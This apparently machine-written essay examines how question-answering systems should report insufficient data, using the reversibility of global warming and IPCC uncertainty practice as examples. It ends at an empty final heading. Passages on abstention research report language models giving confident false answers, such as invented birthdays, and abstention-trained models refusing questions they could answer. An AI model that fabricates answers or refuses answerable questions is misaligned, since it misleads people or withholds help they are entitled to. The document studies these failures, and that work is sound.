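# How a question-answering system should report insufficient data, with the reversibility of global warming as the example

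## What the question asks and what "insufficient data" can mean

A question-answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Every system gets some questions it cannot answer well, and its designers have to decide whether it should then guess, give an answer with a stated uncertainty, ask what the person means, or report that the data are insufficient. The question of whether global warming is reversible is a good test of that decision, because only some parts of it have firm answers and the wording doesn't specify which part the person is asking about.

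The best-known machine that reports insufficient data is Multivac, a giant computer in Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956). In 2061, after Multivac has helped people run the whole Earth on sunlight, two of its technicians bet on whether anyone could restart the sun after it burns out. They ask Multivac, in effect, how to reverse the growth of entropy, a physical measure of how far the universe has run down. It prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". Over the next ten trillion years, people ask five later computers and get the same reply, with the words "as yet" added from the fourth time the question is asked.

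Multivac is right not to guess. A flat "no" would have agreed with all the physics the technicians knew, but it would have been wrong in the story, because the last computer finds a method. The "as yet" in the later versions is also right, because it allows for an answer later.

But the reply leaves out which data are missing, what people already know, and what would settle the matter. The characters read into it whatever they already believed or wanted. One technician calls off the bet. A father on a spaceship reads the printed strip and tells his frightened children that the computer will take care of everything when the time comes. A man who is sure that entropy cannot be reversed exclaims "See!", as if the reply had proved him right. Much later, when someone presses for details, the computer of that age answers that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years. Asked how much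 longer it will need, it repeats the same reply. The last computer eventually collects all the data there are, then finds the answer by working out how they fit together. At that point it lacked analysis, which nobody could have learned from the reply.

Today a person might well put such a question to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train a language model on an immense collection of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. The trained model answers a question by generating one word or piece of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure doesn't require the model to check a record of facts, so it can produce a fluent sentence whether or not the training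 text contained the answer.

### Four reasons for not answering

Like the technicians' question, "Is global warming reversible?" asks whether people can undo a very large physical change, but climate scientists already know much of the answer. A system that replied "insufficient data" would be right about some parts of the question and wrong about others. To identify which, it helps to separate four reasons for withholding a plain answer: the question is underspecified, the evidence is insufficient for anyone, the system has a knowledge gap, or the answer depends on what people will choose to do.

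An underspecified question has different answers under different readings, and nothing in it shows which reading the person means. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has such a question as its title. "Championship" could refer to several competitions, and "richest" could refer to a club's income or its owner's fortune. The system should ask which reading is meant or, if there are only a few, answer each one. The researchers sort such questions by the source of the trouble: a missing component, a word that could refer to several things, or a word whose general meaning is clear but whose application depends on viewpoint or level of detail. The climate question has all three problems. It gives no date for the reversal, "global warming" may mean the average temperature or everything the heat has damaged, and people can disagree about how complete a return must be to count as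 a reversal.

Whether global warming is reversible depends on whether the question is about temperature or damage, because the temperature may come back down while some of the damage remains. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes a scenario from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in which warming passes 1.5°C and has about a 50% chance of returning to that level or below by 2100. Every year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets and coral reefs.

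A system can ask about a gap in a question only if it detects the gap. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) warns that a large language model can silently assume details it never asked about and give a confident answer. The paper calls a question "underspecified" if its meaning is clear but facts are missing, such as a medical question without the patient's test results, and "ambiguous" if it has several readings. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of test questions that a model should hold back from answering, calls both kinds underspecified, the first in context and the second in intent. The climate question is underspecified in intent because it has several readings.

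Clarifying a question doesn't help when nobody has enough evidence to answer it. One example is the question "Have global greenhouse gas emissions peaked?" Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* gives UNEP's estimate for 2025 as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about 0.16 billion tonnes, or roughly a quarter of one per cent, less than in 2024, and the estimate is too uncertain for so small a change to show whether emissions are rising or falling. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly. The overall fall came partly from land use and partly from lower wildfire emissions, which could easily rise again next year. "Insufficient data" is the correct reply here, but a useful reply would also give these figures and say that several more years of data would settle the question.

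A knowledge gap exists when someone has the answer but the system does not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model should have replied "I don't know". A system with access to documents should then try to look the date up, which engineers call retrieval.

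*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on the subject, makes the same distinction between what no human knows and what a particular model lacks. A reply should be worded to reflect this distinction, because "nobody knows" is false when the information exists and only the system lacks it. For instance, a model whose training text ends in the summer of 2026 cannot contain the UNEP estimates, which came out that October, so it should give the date its information ends.

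The wording of a question doesn't help identify such a knowledge gap. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers write 3,437 questions without definite answers and explain why each answer is unknown. The six categories of questions include unsolved problems, questions about the future and questions that are too vague, such as the exact weight of a watermelon. None covers the knowledge gap, and it is hard to see how one could, since the same question about a birthday is easy for one system and impossible for another.

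Some questions, such as "How warm will the world be in 2100?", have answers that depend on what people will choose to do. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* gives UNEP's figures as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges. The Mail & Guardian reports that the figure falls to about 2.1°C if they also meet their additional net-zero targets. Better temperature measurements would not narrow this range, because it reflects decisions that have not yet been made. Climate modellers therefore run their models under assumed emissions, usually without attaching probabilities to the assumptions, and call the results projections. A question-answering system should likewise give a conditional answer that states roughly how much warming to expect if governments take a given course.

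A forecaster could estimate the odds of what governments will do, and those odds may be useful to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. A reply should keep them separate from the physics, especially because some of the people who ask have a say in the outcome. A single number can easily mix the two. According to Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report whom NDTV cites, the 2026 outlook is worse than the previous year's because the United States formally withdrew from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming, and because analysts revised their figures for past emissions upward. The change in the forecast therefore reflects both a political decision and a correction to the data.

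A question-answering system should answer "Can people reverse global warming?" separately from "Will they?" It can largely answer the first from physics and engineering, but the answer to the second depends partly on what people choose to do.

### Abstention, confident error, calibration and coverage

Abstention is a reply that gives no definite answer and says so, for example "I don't know" or "the evidence does not settle this". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly, for a range of behaviour that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals of harmful requests. It counts a reply such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as partial abstention. A system that changes the subject, for example by talking about polar bears when asked about sea ice, has neither answered nor abstained.

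A confident error is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. In language models it is often called a hallucination. The birthday replies are typical, since each gave an exact date without a "perhaps". Kalai and colleagues trace many such errors to facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a birthday from other birthdays, so a model has little evidence for a date that appears only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect a model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training. They reject the explanation that models make these errors because they write one word at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Developers try to reduce the errors in later training, but some remain.

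A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and says it is 70% sure of each answer. If 70 answers are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident. If 90 are correct, it is underconfident, which is also a fault because people will disregard answers they could have used.

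To decide when to abstain, a system needs confidence scores that are well calibrated and also higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A system that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which 400 answers to withhold.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. It should be reported with the error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that receives 100 questions, answers 40 and gets 6 of them wrong has a coverage of 40% and an error rate of 15% among its answers. Lowering the error rate usually lowers coverage too, since the simplest way to make fewer mistakes is to answer only the easiest questions. A system that better judges which of its answers are sound can improve both. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language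 Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide whether to release the answers of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the component had higher coverage than the filter (30.9% compared with 20.2%) and a lower error rate among the answers (14.5% compared with 23.0%).

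These figures measure two opposite failures, confident errors and needless abstentions. A confident error is harmful because the person who receives it has no reason to check it. A needless abstention withholds an answer that the system could have given correctly, and this is often harmful too. Someone who asks whether global warming is reversible and hears only that the data are insufficient may conclude that scientists have no idea, which is false, or that nothing anyone does will make a difference.

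Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it should answer. Wen and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened to models trained on examples of abstention. Amayuelas and colleagues saw a milder effect. After training, their models were generally better at recognising questions without a known answer, but slightly worse at answering questions that had one.

The most cautious possible system replies "I don't know" to every question. It makes no errors, and Kalai and colleagues have to allow for this in their proof that models make errors. But its coverage is zero, and its error rate on answered questions is undefined because it answers none. Its reply also carries no information, because it is the same for the fate of the universe as for the capital of France. Multivac's "insufficient data" was informative to the technicians only because the same machine had plotted the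 routes to Mars and Venus.

A system that answers questions can do worse than a useless one that always abstains. Terven and colleagues used a score that rewards correct answers, penalizes mistakes and gives zero for abstaining, so a system that never answers scores zero. Their component scored higher than the confidence filter on a second set of factual questions, which it had not been trained on, but it still scored below zero.

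## What climate science says about reversing global warming

Two careful web pages give opposite short answers to the question of whether global warming is reversible. The 2013 article *Global Warming* on Skeptical Science, a site that corrects common mistakes about the climate, includes the line "Global warming is not reversible but it is stoppable." NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, begins its page *Can we slow or even reverse global warming?* with "Yes".

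Most of the conflict arises because the two pages address different questions. In the Skeptical Science article, Andy Skuce considers what happens if people simply stop emitting greenhouse gases. He sets aside putting the carbon dioxide back into the ground because that would be a huge and probably unaffordable effort. NOAA's "Yes" covers both slowing and reversing warming, and most of the page is about slowing it. The reversal it describes comes from a gradual natural decline after emissions end, and from proposals such as reflecting sunlight back into space.

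One disagreement is factual, though, and no clarifying question would resolve it. NOAA says the temperature would keep rising for a few decades after all emissions stopped, probably by no more than 0.5°C, while Skuce says the warming would stop immediately.

Someone who asks whether global warming is reversible could be asking at least four questions: Would the temperature fall by itself once emissions stop? Could people lower it by taking carbon dioxide out of the air? Could the rest of the climate, including the ice and living things, go back to how it was? Will any of this happen?

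### Does warming reverse by itself once emissions stop?

Ending carbon dioxide emissions would not reverse global warming, at least not within a lifetime. The temperature would stay roughly where it was when emissions ended. Climate scientists call the temperature change after that point the zero emissions commitment, and their best estimates of it are close to zero.

If carbon dioxide emissions stop, one slow process warms the surface and another cools it, and the two nearly cancel. The oceans take up about 90% of the extra heat and warm slowly, so if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stayed constant, the surface would keep warming for centuries while the oceans caught up. But oceans and plants go on absorbing carbon dioxide, so the amount in the air falls and its heating effect weakens. *10 Years After the Paris Agreement* (Sundvor, 2026) puts both effects at about 0.3% a year.

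Sundvor also gives an equation for this. With simpler symbols, the part for carbon dioxide is:

ΔT = k × [ΔG + (a − b) × G × Δt]

Here ΔT is the change in temperature over Δt years, ΔG is the net carbon dioxide that people add in that time, G is the total they have added since pre-industrial times, and k is the warming per tonne. The rate a describes the oceans' delayed warming, and the rate b describes the natural uptake of carbon dioxide. Because a and b are nearly equal, the second term almost vanishes. When people stop adding carbon dioxide, ΔG is zero and the temperature nearly stops changing.

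If the concentration in the air stayed level instead, b would effectively be zero. Human-caused warming reached 1.38°C in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. At 0.3% a year, it would grow by roughly another 0.2°C in fifty years. Skuce gives a similar figure for his own time, about 0.5°C over two centuries. NOAA's description of continued warming fits this case better than the case where emissions stop.

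The model results also support Skuce. Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025), in *Overshoot*, a review of the research on exceeding 1.5°C and coming back, estimate that the temperature would change by up to 0.3°C in either direction in the half-century after net zero. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, filtered out more of the natural variability and found a slight cooling. Fifty years after emissions stopped abruptly, the median change across their models was 0.19°C of cooling, with a range from 0.44°C of cooling to 0.04°C of warming. Even 0.44°C of cooling would undo less than a third of the warming so far.

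The two rates may not stay equal. Natural sinks have absorbed about half of human carbon dioxide emissions for decades, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Sundvor reports that climate change has weakened the land sink by 25% and the ocean sink by about 7% over the past decade. Skeptical Science mentions one modelling study in which carbon from thawing permafrost offset what the other sinks absorbed, so the carbon dioxide concentration stayed level after emissions ended. In that case, warming would continue.

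The zero emissions commitment also counts only carbon dioxide. Burning less coal would warm the Earth by removing particles that now shade it, while lower methane emissions would cool it. Skuce thought the two effects might balance out. Sundvor has "high confidence" (a grade the next section explains) that warming would halt for some decades at net zero if the effect of the other pollutants also declined.

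"Net zero" also has two meanings. In their national inventories, governments count some of the carbon dioxide that managed forests absorb without human help, while climate modellers treat it as part of natural uptake. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) puts the difference at about 4 to 7 billion tonnes a year. A world that reached net zero only by the governments' method would still be warming, because it would have counted the same uptake twice.

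### Can people bring the temperature down?

People can almost certainly reverse global warming if they remove enough carbon dioxide from the air. The temperature falls when they remove more than they emit, a state called net-negative emissions. Researchers call a path on which warming passes a limit and later returns to it an overshoot. In ordinary English, an overshoot need not include the return, and Reisinger and colleagues warn that this difference causes misunderstandings. By the IPCC's definition, a path that peaks at 1.8°C and settles just under 1.7°C overshoots 1.7°C but not 1.5°C, because it never returns to 1.5°C.

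The amount of carbon dioxide to remove depends on k, which the IPCC estimates at 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The decade in which people emit the gas hardly affects the warming. If removal cools the world as much as emission warms it, 0.1°C of cooling requires removing 0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 220 billion tonnes, with a range of 160 to 370 billion. SWP's *Overshoot* (2025), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, compares the 220 billion tonnes with five years of current emissions, or a hundred years of removal at the current rate.

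The same sum gives the cost of larger reversals:

| Cooling | Net removal in billion tonnes (range) | Per year, if spread over 50 years | Years at the current removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 220 (160–370) | 4.4 | 100 |
| 0.2°C, from 1.7 to 1.5°C | 440 (320–740) | 8.9 | 200 |
| 0.3°C, from 1.8 to 1.5°C | 670 (480–1,110) | 13 | 300 |
| 1.4°C, roughly all warming so far | 3,100 (2,200–5,200) | 62 | 1,400 |

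The last row is only a rough guide because it is calculated as if carbon dioxide had caused all the warming. All the figures are net, so if aircraft, farms and factories still emitted 5 billion tonnes a year, people would have to remove nearly 14 billion to reach a net removal of 8.9 billion.

Cutting methane would also help. Methane breaks down quickly, so its contribution to warming depends mostly on recent emissions, and a lasting cut lowers the temperature even if nothing is removed from the atmosphere. But the cooling can't exceed the warming that methane and the other short-lived pollutants are causing when the temperature peaks. Reisinger and colleagues expect that further methane cuts, further carbon dioxide cuts and more removal could each provide at least 0.1°C of cooling.

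The relation between total emissions and warming is among the best established in climate science, but it comes from a period in which that total has only risen. Nobody has observed the global temperature fall because people removed carbon dioxide. Reisinger and colleagues report that some model studies raise doubts about whether removing carbon dioxide would cool the planet as much as emitting the same amount warms it, while others find no noticeable difference. They expect any asymmetry to be small.

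*flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) sets up a common experiment to test this, running different climate models through positive, zero and negative emissions. Warming in such runs can peak before or after net zero. Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2025) asked researchers at the first international conference on overshoot what was still unknown. Nebojsa Nakicenovic named the possible asymmetry as a major concern, and Richard Betts pointed out that the models' representation of forests and oceans has never been tested in a world of falling temperatures. If these carbon sinks turn out weaker than in the models, people will have to remove more carbon dioxide.

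The amount of net carbon dioxide removal needed is much less certain than the direction of its effect. Schleussner and colleagues ran a single emissions path through a simple climate model 2,237 times with different plausible settings. The path reaches net zero around mid-century and has a median peak close to 1.5°C. The net removal needed to be at 1.5°C in 2100 ranged from zero to 400 billion tonnes in the middle half of the runs, and was higher still in the worst cases. Up to 200 billion tonnes could be needed just to offset warming that continues after net zero. A planner who looks only at the median would miss this range and be overconfident.

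Reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere, could lower the temperature, but it would not remove any carbon dioxide. Schleussner and colleagues warn that trying to reduce the peak of a temperature overshoot this way could commit people to both sunlight reflection and carbon removal for centuries. A complete answer should include this option, but only with both of these caveats.

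### Does the rest of the climate go back too?

Lowering global temperature would reverse some effects of global warming, but not all. According to Reisinger and colleagues, rainfall over land may respond quickly to a fall in global temperature, and Arctic sea ice would recover with a delay of years to decades. Sea level would not fall back for thousands of years.

Researchers call the lags hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on its past as well as on present conditions. *Observationally constrained global warming hysteresis under CO2 removal* (Song, Chan and Yeh, 2026) estimates the size of this effect on global temperature, using a simple three-layer model of the Earth's heat balance fitted to the temperature record. At the same concentration of carbon dioxide, the world in the model is on average 0.7°C warmer while people are removing the gas than it was while the gas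 was building up. The 95% interval is 0.5 to 1.0°C, less than a third as wide as the range of 0.2 to 1.9°C across existing climate models.

The 0.7°C compares temperatures at equal *concentrations* of carbon dioxide, whereas the removal sum uses total *emissions*. The concentration starts to fall even before net zero, while the oceans are still adjusting, so the surface can be warmer than it was decades earlier at the same concentration. Returning to the old temperature therefore requires going below the old concentration for a time. Reisinger and colleagues say explicitly that this kind of hysteresis does not make the warming irreversible. A question-answering system that found only the abstract might wrongly report the 0.7°C as proof that removal doesn't work.

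The same caution applies to several recent studies of particular regions. *Warm and wet anomalies persist across the Pan-Arctic after carbon dioxide removal* (Dong, Min and colleagues, 2025) found hysteresis in both temperature and precipitation across nine models. *Hysteresis of global atmospheric rivers to carbon dioxide removal* (Son, Chung and colleagues, 2026) projects that atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to western coasts, will be more frequent and intense after removal. *Reversibility after reversals?* (Teckentrup, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found southern Amazonia less resilient when carbon dioxide was falling than at the same level when it was rising. The simulated worlds are probably also warmer overall after removal than they were at the same carbon dioxide level before it, so part of each effect may disappear once the global temperature has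 come down.

A cleaner test compares two worlds with the same final temperature, only one of which has been through an overshoot. Schleussner and colleagues did this with two climate models and still found differences lasting for centuries, especially around the North Atlantic. They attribute these differences to the slow recovery of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. In one model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a while and then warmed again, while the effect was weaker in the other. Neither simulation included extra meltwater from Greenland, which could hinder the recovery.

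"Insufficient data" comes closest to being a fair reply on this part of the question. Two models disagree, so a farmer in Ireland cannot use them to find out what a return to 1.5°C would feel like. Reisinger and colleagues say that the research does not yet allow robust projections of the risks under an overshoot. Running the same paired experiments on more models would help.

There is much less doubt about the direction of sea-level change. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that every hundred years spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to the rise by 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres without any overshoot. The high-end estimate is about three times the central one. Bringing the temperature down slowly, by 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade, would avoid about 40 centimetres compared with staying at the peak. Cooling can therefore limit the rise even if it doesn't reverse it, so "irreversible"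 should not be taken to mean that further effort is pointless.

A species that dies out when the temperature passes a threshold does not reappear when the world cools, as the ecologist Christopher Trisos explains in Palmer's *The hard road back from overshoot* (2026). Carbon removal could add to the losses, because new forests and energy crops need land, often in places with many rare species. Deaths from heatwaves during the overshoot are also irreversible, although discussions of "the climate system" tend to leave them out.

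Tipping points are a harder case. They are thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system changes abruptly and sometimes permanently, such as when an ice sheet collapses or the Amazon rainforest dies back. *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot*, from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, says that crossing them becomes more likely the warmer the world gets and the longer it stays warm. Scientists don't know exactly where the thresholds are. Schleussner and colleagues note that the chance of crossing one may remain substantial in the long run unless warming falls below 1°C, half a degree lower than the target governments are now struggling to return to.

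Answering "yes" could be an expensive mistake if a town council asks whether warming is reversible because it is deciding how high to build a sea wall. The council might build for 1.5°C, although the town would first have to get through a higher peak. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that even if a climate hazard were almost fully reversible, the prospect of a decline would matter only to plans that look at least fifty years ahead, and few adaptation plans do.

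### Will it happen?

In September 2026 UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, a report about how the world might pass 1.5°C of warming and return. It was the first assessment by a United Nations agency to state unambiguously that the world would miss the 1.5°C target, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate reality 1.5C overshoot* (2026). To meet the target, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. UNEP now says people should keep the peak low and then bring the temperature down.

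*Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026) gives the UN report's best case as a peak of 1.8°C around mid-century. Under current policies, the report expects 2.6°C by 2100. According to the science magazine Eos, the report also treats 1.8°C as the highest peak from which a return to 1.5°C this century is realistic, so even the best case leaves no margin. Sundvor gives a slightly lower best case of about 1.7°C, but with only a 50% likelihood.

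Carbon removal today is about 2 billion tonnes a year, far below the scale in the table, and almost all of it comes from planting and restoring forests. Borenstein reports UNEP's estimate that tree planting could lower the global temperature by at most 0.1°C. Newer methods, such as filtering carbon dioxide from the air and burying it, removed about 2 million tonnes a year when Schleussner and colleagues wrote, and would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050.

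Governments haven't pledged enough carbon dioxide removal either. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares national pledges with scenarios that meet the Paris temperature goal. The shortfall is 0.3 billion tonnes a year in 2030 and 5.2 billion in 2050.

Limited storage space for carbon may also restrict how far warming can be reversed. Eos quotes a UNEP warning that merely staying at net zero could fill the estimated storage space in sedimentary rock by 2200. Carbon Brief's *Guest post*, by researchers who estimated how much carbon dioxide people can prudently store underground, gives a limit of about 1,460 billion tonnes. That is enough to reverse about 0.7°C of warming if people used all of it for cooling and none to offset continuing emissions. By that estimate, underground storage could bring warming down from 1.8 to 1.5°C, but it could not undo all the warming since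 the nineteenth century.

More research could narrow these technical uncertainties. Geologists can survey rock formations, and engineers can find out what a removal plant costs by building some. In 2024 Schleussner and colleagues concluded that nobody could be confident of bringing temperatures down on the timescales people expect. They recommended preparing the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide as insurance against a strong climate response. Newer work mostly considers how to manage an overshoot rather than how to avoid one, and it gives no reason to be more confident.

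Reversing warming also depends on whether governments are willing to pay for it, which can't be learned from geological surveys. Removing carbon dioxide produces little that anyone would buy, and once a country's emissions are net-negative, a carbon price costs its treasury money instead of raising it. Among European Union member states, SWP found a target for net-negative emissions only in Denmark. Oliver Geden, who co-wrote that paper, told Carbon Brief that without such commitments overshoot may be only "an academic thought experiment". In the same article, Schleussner worries that above about 2°C societies would be too busy coping with the damage to cooperate on reversing the warming, but he adds that there is no good evidence yet for where such a limit lies.

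Experts do offer forecasts. The climate scientist Rob Jackson told Borenstein that overshoot and return was absolutely the best hope and absolutely not likely. A system could report this as Jackson's informed judgement about politics.

Forecasts about a return can also affect whether it happens. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises UNEP for hardly mentioning an end to fossil fuels. Someone who hears that the warming can be reversed later may see less reason to cut emissions now, although delay makes the reversal harder. Joeri Rogelj, one of the UNEP report's authors, told Borenstein that every five years of delay adds at least 0.1°C to the peak. Removing that 0.1°C would take a hundred years at the current rate.

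## How the IPCC reports what it does not know

The IPCC is like a question-answering system made of people. Governments ask it what scientists know about the climate, and several hundred volunteer authors read the published research and write the answers. They do no new research for the reports, so when the literature leaves a question open, they have to find a way to say so. Their best-documented attempt concerned sea level, and many readers misunderstood it.

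### The 2007 sea-level range

In February 2007, in the summary of its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC projected that the average sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the last two decades of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range covered six emissions scenarios. The lowest gave 18 to 38 centimetres and the highest 26 to 59. The table listed these figures under the heading "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

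An ice sheet can raise sea level when its surface melts or when its glaciers flow faster into the ocean. Modellers could calculate surface melting reasonably well, but their models could not reproduce the speed-up that researchers had recently seen in glaciers around the edges of Greenland and Antarctica.

Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist who belonged to the German delegation at the meeting that approved the summary, broke down the sea-level projections on the blog RealClimate (2007). In the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 centimetres from seawater expanding as it warms, 12 from mountain glaciers, minus 3 from snowfall and melting on the ice sheets, and 3 from faster ice flow, for a total of 40. The 3 centimetres from faster ice flow came from assuming that the extra flow of 1993 to 2003 would continue. The IPCC (2007) put the contribution from that extra flow at 0.32 millimetres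 a year, give or take 0.35, so it might have been zero.

The text below the table described what the range left out. If the ice-flow contribution grew linearly with global temperature, the upper ends of the scenarios' ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres. The authors could not exclude larger values, but wrote that understanding was "too limited to assess their likelihood" or to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

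This is a much better report of insufficient data than Multivac's because the IPCC named the missing process, gave a rough size for one case and explained what it could not estimate. In a longer technical summary, the IPCC (2007) also said that models of the processes that could cause large, rapid ice loss were missing.

Many readers took only the number, and newspapers and blogs reported that the IPCC had lowered its worst case from the 88 centimetres of its 2001 report to 59, or in some accounts 43. Rahmstorf showed that these figures were not comparable. The 88 included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about land ice, ran to 2100 instead of the mid-2090s, and was the top of a 95% interval, while the new range was a 90% interval. The IPCC had written in a footnote that the 2001 ranges would have been similar to the new ones if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way. It had become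 less sure about the ice, so it left most of that uncertainty out of the new range, which made the printed range narrower.

Some sources kept the caveat. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Future Sea Level Changes* gave the range of 18 to 59 centimetres together with the assumption about ice flow and the higher figures that faster flow would produce. But Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, complained that people often cited the 59 centimetres without the caveat. They argued that a number in a prominent table draws attention, while readers often ignore the sentences that qualify it.

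Before publication, the German delegation had proposed taking the ice-flow term out of the table and discussing ice flow in the text, so that the range would contain only what the models could calculate. Nobody supported the idea. One reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

The full 2007 report explains why the IPCC left the ice out. In 2001 the IPCC had called a rapid response of the ice sheets during this century "very unlikely". New observations had since reopened the possibility, because the models behind that judgement lacked some of the processes now thinning the ice at its edges. But the full report came out in May, three months after the summary and the headlines.

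O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed scientists involved and found that the new observations only partly explained why it was hard to agree on a projection for West Antarctica. The choice of people for the writing teams and the division of the subject among chapters also made agreement harder. Other IPCC teams had handled disagreement differently. For example, the team assessing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide printed the whole range of estimates. The sea-level authors could have done the same and labelled the numbers as highly uncertain, although O'Reilly and colleagues allow that the sea-level authors may have been right not to force a consensus.

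The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, quotes that study at length in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She blames overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to tell readers plainly what had changed, but sees no misconduct. Her second point seems right, because someone who had planned around "very unlikely" needed to know that the IPCC no longer supported that judgment.

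### Grading the evidence before giving odds

In 2007, the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts and the ways of cutting emissions, each expressed uncertainty in their own way. An outside review asked for a common approach, and thirteen scientists set one out in the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Authors used it for the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. Jessica O'Reilly recounts the history in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part IV* (2022), a group of studies of how the IPCC works.

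An IPCC author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good work agree. A hundred runs of one climate model are a lot of evidence of one type, and they can all share the same mistake.

Next, the IPCC grades the agreement as low, medium or high. The two grades give nine combinations, from "limited evidence, low agreement" to "robust evidence, high agreement".

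Each chapter team uses these two grades to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams could choose different levels for "medium evidence, high agreement". Each team must therefore explain how it chose the level in a "traceable account" in the chapter. Under the note, a team should report only the two grades, without a confidence level, when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

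Only then do they ask whether the evidence supports a probability. If it does, they can use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". An author who knows the probability is 90 to 95% loses information by choosing a word, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer the numbers in that case. A likelihood normally implies high or very high confidence in the evidence behind it. An author with less confidence should say so next to the likelihood.

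The note also lists six levels of precision for reporting on a quantity, and authors should use the highest level the evidence allows. At the lowest, where scientists barely understand the process, authors give the grades for evidence and agreement and explain what the result depends on. At the second, they say whether the quantity will go up or down. The remaining levels are an order of magnitude, a range, a probability, and a full probability distribution. A system that can only answer or abstain cannot report what is known at the intermediate levels.

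The rapid ice flow question of 2007 shows how the note would apply, although the note did not exist yet. An author could reasonably call the evidence limited, because it consisted of about ten years of observations and some models that lacked the relevant processes. Agreement was low, since the summary reported "no consensus" on the size of the effect. The author would therefore write "limited evidence, low agreement", give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood, and name what the answer depends on, which was mainly how much floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. The expansion of warming seawater would be rated much higher because the physics is simple and the models agree on it. The author would then report the two separately, much as the German delegation wanted.

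By the Fifth Assessment in 2013, researchers had learned enough to give a "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100. The sea-level chapter, by Church, Clark and colleagues, also states with medium confidence that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. It reports "insufficient evidence" to evaluate the probability of any particular level above the likely range.

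Some readers again mistook the top of the "likely" range for a worst case, and Church and colleagues had to write a letter correcting them. By the IPCC's definition, up to a third of the probability can lie outside a "likely" range. If half of that third were above it, a town that built its sea wall to the top of the range would have about a one in six chance of building too low.

In the note, Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that people in a group tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, or to stay close to the previous report's conclusions. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They add that experts underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from a wrong or incomplete understanding of how something works, as happened in the 2001 judgement on ice sheets.

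### Why "low confidence" doesn't mean "unlikely"

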